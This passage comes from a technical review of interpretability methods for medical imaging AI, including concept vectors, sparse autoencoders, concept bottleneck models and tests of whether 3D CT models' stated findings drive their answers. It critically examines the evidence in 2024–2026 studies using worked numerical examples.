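The coefficients $v$ give the direction in which the diameter grows, and the derivative of the cancer score along that direction shows whether the score would rise or fall. This is meaningful only if the regression also predicts the diameter in scans that were not used to fit it.

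In *Rad4XCNN*, Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024) relate the features that a convolutional network has learned to many radiomic features at once, over a whole dataset. Radiomic features are measurements with known meanings, calculated by fixed formulas, that describe the brightness, shape and texture of an outlined region. The researchers tested the method on breast cancer classification from 2D ultrasound images, with 237 patients from Palermo for tuning and internal testing and 115 from Cefalù for external validation.

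Prinzi and colleagues emphasise that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but this is true of any post-hoc explanation, because the network stays the same. The harder problem is interpreting a correlation between a learned feature and a texture measure. The feature might actually follow lesion size, which can also affect texture measures.

### How concept vectors mislead

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) examined three weaknesses of concept vectors on 2D images, including photographs and artificial pictures of coloured shapes. It also showed how these weaknesses can affect a melanoma classifier.

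Nicolson found that a concept's vector in one layer generally has no counterpart in another layer that affects the network in the same way, so the TCAV score can change with the layer. A researcher who tries ten layers and reports only the most convincing one could therefore find support for almost any concept. Nicolson recommends fitting vectors in several layers.

A concept can also get a high TCAV score because it overlaps with another concept. Suppose one activation follows the size of a nodule, another follows its spikiness, and the cancer score is three times the first. Spikiness then has no effect on the cancer score. But if the spiky nodules in the example set are also larger, the linear classifier can use both activations to separate them and arrive at the vector (0.6, 0.8). The derivative of the cancer score along this vector is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 in every scan, which gives spikiness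 the maximum TCAV score of 1.0. Repeating the test with 500 different sets of counterexamples wouldn't reveal the mistake if the counterexamples were always smaller nodules. If the spiky and smooth nodules had the same sizes, the vector would be close to (0, 1) and the derivative close to zero.

Random counterexamples can cause a similar error. Many random chest scans contain no nodule, so a vector that separates them from scans of spiculated nodules may mostly represent the presence of a nodule rather than its spiculation. Smooth nodules are better counterexamples, but someone has to find and label them.

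The third weakness is that the concept vector depends on position. TCAV flattens a convolutional layer's output into one list, so the vector has a separate weight for every feature map at every cell. If most of the example nodules lie in the upper right lung, the vector will partly mean "upper right lung". Nicolson shows that plotting the size of the weights at each position can reveal this. With 256 feature maps, the vector has 16,384 weights for an 8 × 8 grid and 131,072 for an 8 × 8 × 8 grid. Thirty small nodules would leave most of the 512 cells in the volume without an example.

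Averaging each feature map over the whole grid removes the dependence on position but also dilutes small findings. A nodule that fills one cell contributes 1/64 of the average on the flat grid and only 1/512 in the volume.

### Encoded but not used

A network can encode a concept without using it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models outside medicine, distinguishes information that researchers can read from activations from information that affects the output. For example, if an Alzheimer's model encoded the scanner's manufacturer, a probe (a linear classifier trained on the activations) could identify the manufacturer every time, even if the later layers didn't use that information. TCAV goes further than a probe by including the gradient of the model's output, but the example of size and spikiness shows that it can still attribute the output to a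 concept the model doesn't use.

Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, looked for concepts in Pillar-0, a foundation model that summarises a whole chest CT volume in 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, they used 600 labelled scans to rank the channels by how often a scan with the finding had a higher value than a scan without it. A simple detector built from the ten best channels had an average AUC of 0.798 on 1,564 other scans, compared with 0.793 for all 1,152 channels. The same method had an AUC of 0.839 over 30 findings on Merlin, a foundation model for abdominal CT.

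Ten channels are therefore enough to read a finding, but they may not be specific to it. The lists for calcified arteries and calcified coronary arteries share nine of their ten channels. This overlap makes sense medically, but it makes the two findings hard to tell apart using those channels.

The researchers then set each finding's ten channels to zero and ran their detectors again. The finding's AUC fell by only 0.006 on average, although the paper's abstract describes its score as collapsing. The AUC of the other findings fell by 0.00003. The first drop is about 200 times the second, not 20 times as the paper says, but it is still tiny. A detector that used only those ten channels would have dropped to an AUC of 0.5, since all of its inputs would be zero. The detectors in this test must have used other channels too, and those channels contained nearly the same information. The ten channels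 are sufficient to detect the finding, but the test does not show that they are necessary.

Even a large drop would have applied only to the researchers' own detectors. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) explains that Pillar-0 produces a general summary of the scan and that users train a separate prediction step for each task. A hospital would have to repeat the test with the prediction step it uses to learn whether a diagnosis depends on a channel.

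### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. Inspecting single activations avoids this limit, but one activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, trained one on Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model for mammograms, with this objective:

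$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\, z - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activations $a$ into feature values $z$, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns these back into activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes most of them to zero.

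For example, the activations (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two features and has a penalty of 7λ. They can also be written as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one feature and has a penalty of 5λ. Both reproduce the activations exactly, so if this combination is common, training favours a dictionary with a feature for it. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values.

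The features have no names at first. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the images that activate it most strongly, compare its values with clinical data, or measure how well it overlaps with expert outlines. Some ask an AI model to describe the images. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these interpretations as hypotheses, which researchers can test by intervening in the model.

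The basic intervention is to switch a feature off. If feature $j$ has the value $z_j$ and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d_j$, the altered activations and the effect on the output are:

$$a' = a - z_j d_j, \qquad \Delta_j = S_c(a) - S_c(a')$$

Subtracting only this feature keeps errors in the rest of the reconstruction from affecting the result. The altered activations may still be unlike any the later layers normally receive, the same problem black patches cause in a scan. A good control is to switch off unrelated features that are equally active. If they change the score just as much, the test is weak evidence that the concept itself matters.

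### Evidence from radiology models

Most of the medical evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from 2D images, including Nakka's work on mammograms and earlier studies of chest X-rays. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) studied networks that outline brain tumours on single MRI slices. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used both CT and MRI, but also one slice at a time. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used whole brain MRI volumes instead.

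| Study | Input | Dictionary size | Naming and validation | Intervention inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka | 2D mammograms | 16,384 | Average activity when the concept is present; overlap with lesion outlines | Yes, groups of features switched off |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2D brain MRI slices | 16 times the number of activations | Position in the brain; overlap with tumour outlines | Yes, features strengthened, weakened or switched off |
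| Wesp and colleagues | 2D CT and MRI slices | Up to 8,192 | Descriptions by an AI model, checked by a separate run of the same model | No |
| Nerrise and colleagues | 3D brain MRI | 1,536, of which 161 were ever active | Age-adjusted correlations; repeated in a second group of patients | No, only in a separate classifier |

#### Mammograms

Nakka found that keeping about ten features and switching off all the others nearly preserved the original AUC in several cases. Switching off more than the top ten caused AUC to drop sharply. This is evidence that the classifier depends on some of those features, but not that it depends on the named concept. Nakka chose the features by their average activity, so the selection can include features that are always active. One of them responded to the background and was active whether or not the mammogram showed a suspicious calcification. Switching off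 the features one at a time would show which ones the classifier depends on.

The overlap with lesions was also modest. The paper describes the features for calcifications as better aligned with the outlines than those for masses. However, its localisation scores for the model fine-tuned on mammograms were higher for masses, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.11 for calcifications on a scale from 0 to 1.

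#### Brain tumour slices

Ahmed and colleagues used interventions to correct a network's mistakes. A network trained on adults tended to mark too much swelling when they applied it to children. Weakening the features for swelling raised the overlap with expert outlines from 39% to 74%. They also applied a network trained on children to adults, and strengthened the same features. The method that worked best for swelling raised its overlap from 45% to 49%, but lowered average performance across all labels from 70.6% to 69.2%. Another experiment provides a useful control, because adjusting random features had little effect.

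The researchers tried many strengths and judged the results against expert outlines. A hospital would not have an outline for a new patient, so the 74% is closer to a best case than to expected performance. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the model's uncertainty to choose the strength instead.

#### CT and MRI slices

Wesp and colleagues tested whether their features had recognisable meanings, using only the 100 most coherent features from each of two image models, one general and one biomedical. For each feature, an AI model described the images that activated it most. A separate run of the same AI model then had to pick that description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of the general model's features and 70 of the biomedical model's, compared with 20 expected by chance. No expert checked the descriptions. The features mostly corresponded to the type of scan,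 the viewing plane and the body part. The dataset left out diseased patients, so the study provides no evidence about features for disease.

The study also included sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Their reconstructions were sometimes almost as accurate as those for the trained networks, but their best AUC for recognising anatomy was 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the trained networks' original activations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful. The study's headline result, that ten features of the biomedical model keep 87.8% of its AUC, is also weaker than it sounds, because random guessing would keep 55%.

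#### Whole brain volumes

Nerrise and colleagues faced the problem that almost everything in an ageing brain changes together. They named each feature by its correlation with diagnosis, sex, a gene variant and other illnesses after adjusting for age:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{fa}\, r_{da}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{fa}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{da}^2}}$$

Here $r_{fd}$ is the correlation between the feature and the diagnosis, and $r_{fa}$ and $r_{da}$ are their correlations with age. If the three correlations are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the adjusted correlation is only 0.14.

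Only 23 features in a standard sparse autoencoder were ever active. Nerrise and colleagues raised this number to 161 by encouraging similar scans to have similar feature values. They used the 16 most frequently active features to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. The AUC was 0.746, compared with 0.734 for 16 numbers from principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data. All 16 features had a clinical label, but only five were linked to Alzheimer's disease, while six were linked to sex and five to the gene variant. Among all 161 features, 122 had no specific label.

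A separate classifier trained on the features lost 0.017 in AUC when the researchers removed those related to Alzheimer's. This shows that these features help with the prediction, but not that the brain model itself uses them.

The brain maps for individual features should also be read with caution. Nerrise and colleagues made each map by averaging the model's attention over the 50 scans that most activated the feature. Each scan has a single attention map, shared by all features, so the features' maps differ only because they average different scans. If a feature mostly activates on older patients, its map shows where the model attends in older patients, which may have nothing to do with the feature.

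### What volumes add

Few 3D scans come with labels for individual concepts. Large CT collections often label findings for the whole scan, such as "lung nodule", but rarely record properties like spiculation. With 60 examples and 131,072 activations, a linear classifier can nearly always perfectly separate the examples labelled as having a concept from the rest, even if the labels are random. We can only tell whether it has found a concept by measuring its accuracy on new patients.

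Nicolson works around the shortage of labelled images by making concept vectors from text, and demonstrates this on 2D chest X-rays. The method might work less well on CT volumes for now. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got an AUC of 0.682 when they detected findings by comparing Pillar-0's summaries with written descriptions, compared with 0.798 when they used labelled scans.

Many concepts, such as the shape of a nodule, span several slices, so slice-by-slice features capture only part of them. Prinzi and colleagues criticise an earlier study for taking learned features from a single slice but descriptions of the lesion from several.

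Neighbouring slices can also make a feature look more meaningful than it is. Wesp and colleagues had 909,873 images from only 1,844 scans, or nearly 500 per scan. They called a feature coherent if the ten images that activated it most showed the same organs. Ten neighbouring slices from one patient would pass that test easily. Allowing only one slice per patient would make the test much stricter.

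Processing the whole volume at once avoids these problems but can lose small findings. Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, trained linear classifiers on the summaries that ten CT foundation models produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.26 for solid nodules, 0.05 for hazy "ground-glass" nodules and 0.02 for partly solid ones. Large or high-contrast findings, such as medical devices and fluid around the lungs, were much easier to detect. If a linear classifier can barely detect a nodule from a summary, a concept vector fitted to the same summary is unlikely to capture the nodule's spiky edge.

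Chevli and colleagues blame the averaging of the whole scan into one summary. That is plausible, but they did not compare the summary with the activations near each nodule, so the models may lose the information before the averaging. Reading those local activations would be a good test, though not every model keeps enough detail. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) compared several models on one lung cancer scan. The activations of Merlin and CT-FM were too coarse to locate much. Those of CT-CLIP, which learned from chest CT scans and their reports, were finer but varied strongly with position in the scan. A concept vector for CT-CLIP would therefore need examples and counterexamples from the same parts of the lung.

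## Models that predict through named clinical concepts

A concept bottleneck model has concepts built in, whereas concept vectors and sparse autoencoders are used to find concepts in a network that was trained without them. One part of the model turns the scan into scores for a fixed list of concepts, such as spiculation and calcification, and another part computes the answer from those scores. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Its main attraction is that a radiologist who disagrees with a score can change it and see the new answer.

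### From scan to concepts to answer

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the general form as two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $g$ predicts the concept scores $\hat{c}$ from the scan $x$, and $f$ predicts the answer $\hat{y}$ from the scores. Both can be neural networks, but $f$ is often just a weighted sum. For a probability of cancer $p$, this gives:

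$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k w_k\,\hat{c}_k$$

The left side is the log-odds, $w_k$ is the weight of concept $k$, and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose spiculation has a weight of 0.8. The model rates a nodule's spiculation as 4 out of 5 and predicts a 62% probability of cancer, which is a log-odds of 0.49. A radiologist who thinks 2 is more accurate can change the score without editing the scan. This lowers the log-odds by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, to −1.11, and the probability to 25%.

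Training requires scans that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. There are three ways to do it:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the experts' concept labels, and $f$ learns to predict the answer from those same labels. Researchers connect them afterwards.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ predicts.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

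With independent training, $f$ is not trained on $g$'s mistakes, so it may rely heavily on a concept that $g$ predicts badly. Sequential training lets $f$ learn to give that concept less weight. Joint training can make the concepts less accurate in order to improve the final answer, and if $\lambda$ were zero, training would not tie the concept values to the concepts they are named after.

Correcting concepts also tests the model. If $f$ uses the concepts as experts do, its answers should become more accurate as users correct more concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this property intervenability and notes that corrections can also serve as hints. For example, a radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model processes the image.

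However, only the step from concepts to answer is transparent. The function $g$ is an ordinary neural network, so its spiculation score can depend on anything in the scan. Earlier work that Espinosa Zarlenga cites used saliency maps to show that even an accurate concept score may not be based on the concept's own features.

### Eight nodule attributes and one measurement

Tushar, Adamo and Rubin built concept bottlenecks for lung nodules on two true 3D CT foundation models, which they left unchanged, in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (August 2026). CT-FM was trained on whole CT scans, while FMCIB specialises in nodules.

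The concepts came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which up to four chest radiologists rated each nodule. The eight concepts are subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see), internal structure, calcification, roundness, sharpness of the margin, lobulation (a bumpy outline), spiculation and texture. The researchers used 2,610 of these nodules to train linear models that predict the median ratings from each foundation model's summary of the nodule. They then trained an additive model on 5,302 nodules from another collection to predict malignancy from the eight predicted concepts and the nodule's size.

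The predicted concepts matched the radiologists' ratings only modestly. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for, on nodules the linear models had not seen:

| Concept | CT-FM | FMCIB |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Spiculation | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Texture | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Lobulation | 0.05 | 0.15 |

For calcification, roundness and internal structure, $R^2$ was near zero with both models. An $R^2$ of 0.17 means that the typical error is only about 9% smaller than if the model gave every nodule the average rating. On the nodules used for training, FMCIB's $R^2$ was about 0.98, but this figure is misleading on its own because FMCIB's summary has 4,096 numbers, which a linear model can use to fit the ratings of 2,610 nodules almost exactly.

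Both bottleneck models had an AUC of 0.86 on 581 held-out nodules. On 2,487 nodules from another hospital, the AUC was 0.72 with CT-FM and 0.73 with FMCIB. Nodule size alone gave AUCs of 0.86 and 0.73 on the same two sets.

This result weakens the claim that the concepts explain the prediction. The model's arithmetic shows exactly how much each concept contributed, for example that lobulation added 0.3 to the log-odds. But the eight concepts did not measurably improve how well the model separated malignant from benign nodules. For most patients, the accurate explanation would be that the nodule is large or small.

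The concepts still change individual predictions. When Tushar and colleagues raised FMCIB's lobulation score from a low value to a high one and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk rose by 7 percentage points on average, a large increase in a collection where 9% of nodules are malignant. A doctor could therefore see lobulation listed as an important reason for a high score, even though including the concepts did not improve how well the scores ranked patients.

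As with concept vectors, the concept scores may partly reflect size if larger nodules tend to be more lobulated. Comparing nodules of the same size would show whether the concepts add anything beyond size. Having radiologists rate some nodules in the malignancy datasets would also help, because the study measured the concepts' accuracy only on LIDC-IDRI.

### Learning concepts from few labels

Concept labels take a lot of work to produce because an expert has to rate every lesion. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) reduced the number of labels needed by adding general knowledge about how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant lesions.

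For patients without concept labels, training pushes the average prediction of each concept towards its expected frequency. If 60% of malignant nodules are spiculated, the average spiculation score in a batch of unlabelled malignant nodules should be about 0.6. This target doesn't identify which nodules are spiculated.

The same knowledge sets the starting weights of the final step:

$$w_k = \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 1) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 0)$$

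The logit converts a probability into log-odds. If 70% of spiculated nodules and 30% of smooth ones were malignant, spiculation would start with a weight of about 1.7.

Ma and Gilhuijs tested the method on 3D crops of LIDC-IDRI nodules and on flat mammogram images. These are the results when 10% of patients had concept labels:

| Lesions | Concept AUC, ordinary bottleneck | Concept AUC, with prior knowledge | Diagnosis AUC, with prior knowledge | Diagnosis AUC after correcting concepts |
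|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules (3D) | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 |
| Breast masses (2D) | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications (2D) | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 |

The concept scores improved in all three tasks, but for nodules they were still not much better than guessing. The saving in labels is also smaller than the 10% figure suggests, because the researchers calculated the frequencies from the concept labels of all the training patients. Frequencies set by hand from general radiology knowledge worked nearly as well as the calculated ones for nodules, but clearly worse for mammograms.

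Concept scores could also improve without the model detecting the concepts themselves. The model could estimate malignancy directly and derive every concept score from that estimate. Because spiculated nodules are more often malignant, the resulting score would still predict spiculation better than chance. The starting weights would help by setting which concept scores rise and which fall as the malignancy estimate increases. This fits the finding that removing the starting weights usually hurt the concept scores more than removing any other part of the method. Ma and Gilhuijs suggest instead that the weights stabilise training. Measuring the concept AUC separately among malignant and benign lesions would help distinguish these explanations.

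The increase from 0.764 to 0.903 after correction is weaker evidence for letting radiologists edit the concepts than it appears, because the software replaced every wrong concept with the correct label, and a real user would not know which ones were wrong. The malignancy labels are also radiologists' ratings, not biopsy results. The same readers supplied the concepts and the diagnosis, so a model that receives their concept ratings can more easily predict their opinion about cancer. The test also left out nodules with a median malignancy rating in the middle of the scale, which are probably the hardest to classify.

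### Reasoning from disease to finding

An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts disease from findings, although in the patient the disease causes the findings. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) built a model that follows the causal direction, from disease to findings. They tested it only on 2D chest X-rays.

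A radiologist filled in a table of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels, marking each link as strong, weak or absent. The model then uses a "noisy-OR" rule, in which each disease has its own chance of producing a finding:

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to finding $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears when none of the diseases is present. Training adjusts the strengths but can't add a link that the radiologist left out. To make a diagnosis, the model applies Bayes' rule, which combines these probabilities with how common each disease is.

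In an invented example, pneumonia causes opacities (cloudy areas on the X-ray) with a strength of 0.5, heart failure with a strength of 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Pneumonia alone produces opacities in 52.5% of patients, and both diseases together in 71.5%. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, finding opacities in a patient without heart failure raises the probability of pneumonia to 54%. In a patient known to have heart failure, it rises only to 16%, because heart failure can already explain the opacities. A simple weighted sum can't reproduce this, since it adds the same amount for opacities in both patients.

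The researchers trained and tested the models on 40,083 X-rays with their reports. The causal model had an average AUC of 0.797. A version without the radiologist's constraints, which learned all its links from data, scored 0.763, an ordinary concept bottleneck with a decision tree scored 0.736, and a network without concepts scored 0.683. The unconstrained version also learned some absurd links, such as one with a strength of 0.46 from a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" X-ray.

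The comparison between the two causal versions is good evidence that the radiologist's table helped. The evidence that the causal direction itself helped is weaker, because the ordinary bottleneck also used a different kind of classifier. Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports by matching phrases, so some links between them are close to definitions, such as the link between "pleural disease" and "pleural effusion". This may partly explain why the models with concepts did so much better than the one without.

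The model is causal in a narrower sense than the structural causal models that simulate a patient without a disease. Its probabilities follow the direction of cause and effect, but nobody tested it by intervening on a disease or changing an image.

### When a concept score carries hidden information

Concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose radiologists gave every nodule in a group a spiculation rating of 3, and half the nodules are malignant. The rating can't show which ones, but a jointly trained model could score the malignant nodules 3.1 and the benign ones 2.9. Every score is within 0.1 of the correct rating, so the concept looks accurate, yet $f$ can use the small difference to predict the diagnosis by giving the score a large weight. If a radiologist then corrects a score to exactly 3, that difference disappears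 and the prediction becomes no better than chance, even though the correction was right.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage occurs when the model passes on graded scores instead of a plain yes or no, and that researchers have found it after both joint and sequential training. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures it by comparing the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ with the true one $C_i$:

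$$\text{leakage}_i = I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here the answer $Y$. In the nodule example, the true rating doesn't reduce this uncertainty and the score removes it entirely, so the leakage is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. A similar measure captures how much information the concepts share with each other. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test, in which one simple classifier predicts the answer from the true concepts and another predicts it from the predicted concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted concepts contain extra information about the answer.

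A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage (0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck) because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

Researchers can prevent leakage into the answer by rounding the scores, so that 2.9 and 3.1 both become 3. Independent training also helps, because $f$ learns only from experts' labels and so can't learn what the decimals mean. Preventing leakage usually lowers accuracy, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. On a dataset of bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga found that removing concepts lowered accuracy more in independently trained models than in models that could leak.

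For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. A model can use extra information as long as its answers still improve when users correct the concepts, and training can encourage this by also minimising the model's error when every concept is replaced with its true value. This is a good reply to the complaint that leakage makes corrections unreliable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But if a model computes its answer from rounded concepts alone, those concepts explain its output completely, even when the output is wrong about the patient. With leakage, the concepts leave out part of the reason for the output, and on a medical scan that part could be a shortcut such as the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that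 shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general.

### Missing concepts and disagreement between radiologists

The eight LIDC-IDRI attributes do not include a nodule's size, position in the lung or growth since an earlier scan. Tushar and colleagues added size as a separate input, but a model cannot measure growth from a single scan, whatever concepts it uses.

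A longer list can help, but experts can't always say in advance which concepts a task will need. Some models use a list generated by a language model, although Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models still tend to be less accurate than networks without concepts. Other models also pass $f$ a set of unnamed numbers, called a side channel. This restores accuracy but lets the model bypass the concepts. Researchers who use a side channel should at least report how much accuracy falls when they swap its numbers between patients. If it falls a lot, the named concepts are only a small part of the explanation.

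A concept also needs a correct value, but radiologists often disagree about what it is, so a correction is only as reliable as the person who makes it. In the earlier example, the model predicted 62% with a spiculation score of 4. The prediction falls to 25% if one radiologist changes the score to 2, and rises to 78% if another changes it to 5.

Both nodule studies reduce the readers' ratings to a median, which hides this problem. Ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, so Ma and Gilhuijs would label that nodule as spiculated, just like one that every reader rated 3. Disagreement also limits how accurate a concept score can be. If half the variation in the ratings came from differences between readers, even a perfect model could not reach an $R^2$ above 0.5. Some of the low values in Tushar and colleagues' study may therefore be due to disagreement between readers rather than to the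 foundation models.

Rafferty and colleagues relied on one radiologist for both the concepts and the links. They defend this choice on the grounds that the findings are standard and that a single radiologist normally writes each report. That makes the table realistic, but another radiologist might have drawn different links. It would be better to train the model on all the readers' ratings and show the range of answers they produce. A doctor would learn more from a range of 25% to 78%, depending on the rating for spikiness, than from a single number.

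### Explanations in sentences and outlines

A 3D vision-language model gives written answers to questions about a scan. It doesn't need a fixed list of concepts because it can mention any finding in its vocabulary. But its design doesn't force the answer to depend on the findings it describes.

*NV-Reason-CT* presents a model of this kind for chest and abdominal CT that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Some of its training examples came from radiologists who recorded their thoughts while reading scans. Many more came from software that rewrote finished reports as if a radiologist were discovering the findings one at a time. The software already had the conclusions when it wrote the reasoning, although in an explanation the reasoning is supposed to come first. A later round of training rewarded the model for listing the correct findings, following the report format and staying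 within a length limit. None of these rewards depended on whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

The reasoning also doesn't seem to make the answers more accurate. On abdominal CT, the model's F1 score was 0.766 with reasoning switched off and 0.753 with it on, though the answers were scored slightly differently in the two runs. Two radiologists who read ten cases gave the reasoning an average of 4.75 out of 5 for correct statements about key observations. Those ratings measure how plausible the reasoning is, and the paper cautions that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

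Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*, trained a model that can outline each finding it reports. The outlines make mistakes easier to catch, since a doctor can see whether a reported nodule is actually a blood vessel. They are still rough for findings described in free text, with an average Dice overlap of 0.29.

Asking for an outline also improved the answers. When the researchers removed that request from the prompt, the larger version's average F1 for detecting 18 types of lesion fell from 0.562 to 0.505. This doesn't show that the answer depends on the outlined region. The language part of the model produces a special marker, which a separate decoder turns into an outline, so the outline is a second output alongside the answer. The score may be higher with the request simply because the longer prompt resembles more of the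 model's training examples. Xie and colleagues could test whether the answer depends on the outlined region by erasing that region from the scan and asking the question again.

### Did the stated reason drive the answer?

In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) erased whole organs from CT volumes to test whether a model's findings depended on them. They replaced the organ with values typical of fat or soft tissue, plus some noise, and compared the effect with that of erasing an unrelated organ. If a model detects a mass in the right kidney, erasing the kidneys should remove that finding, but erasing the stomach should not.

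They also trained their own model to respond correctly to such edits. It stopped reporting 96% to 99% of the findings in an erased organ, compared with 69% for the best of the other models that write answers.

The researchers ran more detailed tests on encoders, which score how well a sentence matches a scan instead of writing text. The table shows their own encoder and three existing or comparison models. The column for erased organs shows how much more AUC fell when the relevant organ was erased than when an unrelated one was. The next column shows how often the encoder gave a sentence with the correct side, left or right, a higher score than the same sentence with the sides swapped. The last two columns show how often removing a lesion lowered the encoder's score more than making the same edit to healthy tissue. Guessing would give 50% in the last three columns.

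| Encoder | AUC, chest CT | AUC lost with organ erased | Correct side | Chest lesions | Abdominal tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.732 | 0.019 | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| COLIPRI | 0.822 | 0.105 | 51% | 70% | 64% |
| COLIPRI, retrained on the same data | 0.864 | 0.121 | 53% | 68% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues' encoder | 0.877 | 0.285 | 77% | 75% | 71% |

The last two encoders are almost equally accurate, but one depends on the correct organ far more than the other, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. An encoder can legitimately depend somewhat less on the correct organ, because a disease can leave signs outside its main organ.

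The improvement may be partly specific to the test. Liu and colleagues trained their encoder on scans with erased organs, so it could have learned to recognise an erased organ and lower the score for anything in it. Comparing with an unrelated organ doesn't rule this out. The lesion test is more convincing because it replaces only the lesion with normal tissue from the same organ. On this test, the new encoder's advantage is much smaller, and it almost disappears for abdominal tumours.

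Erasing an organ tests whether the findings depend on the scan, but researchers have to change the written reasons to test whether the answer depends on them. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with two models on 2D medical images. They changed one detail in the model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and checked whether the answer changed to match.

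The result depended on how the researchers presented the edited text. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it and let the model continue, the answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they supplied the same text as outside evidence, the answer followed it in 33.3% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. Edits that changed the side affected both models' answers least.

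These models evidently use their written reasoning in most cases. Their answers usually matched the edited text, even though the edits contradicted reasoning the models had produced from the unchanged image. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with plain grey, the models relied on the text even more. An answer can therefore depend on a stated reason that has little to do with the image, and one mistaken sentence can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

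None of these studies tests both steps, from scan to reasons and from reasons to answer, in the same 3D model. A combined test could start with a model that writes that the right kidney contains a mass and answers that the scan is abnormal. Researchers could replace the mass with normal kidney tissue and run the model again to see whether the sentence depends on the mass. They could then restore the mass, change the sentence to "no mass in the right kidney" and let the model finish to see whether the answer depends on the sentence. They could also remove the mass but keep the original sentence. If the model still answered "abnormal", the sentence would be enough to produce the answer without the mass.

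## Explaining scans that change over time

A doctor can check "the right kidney contains a mass" against a single CT volume. Checking "the heart pumps out too little blood" requires comparing the heart at different moments, because pumping is a change over time. An explanation of a model that measures pumping has to include the same comparison.

*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (Noh and Chan, 2026) reports that existing work on explaining medical video over time mostly concerns how well the heart pumps. Much of it uses echocardiography (heart ultrasound), which is 2D plus time, not 4D. Most of the data comes from one public collection, EchoNet-Dynamic, which has 10,030 videos from Stanford. Experts traced the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in only two frames of each video.

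### Why a map for each frame misses the change

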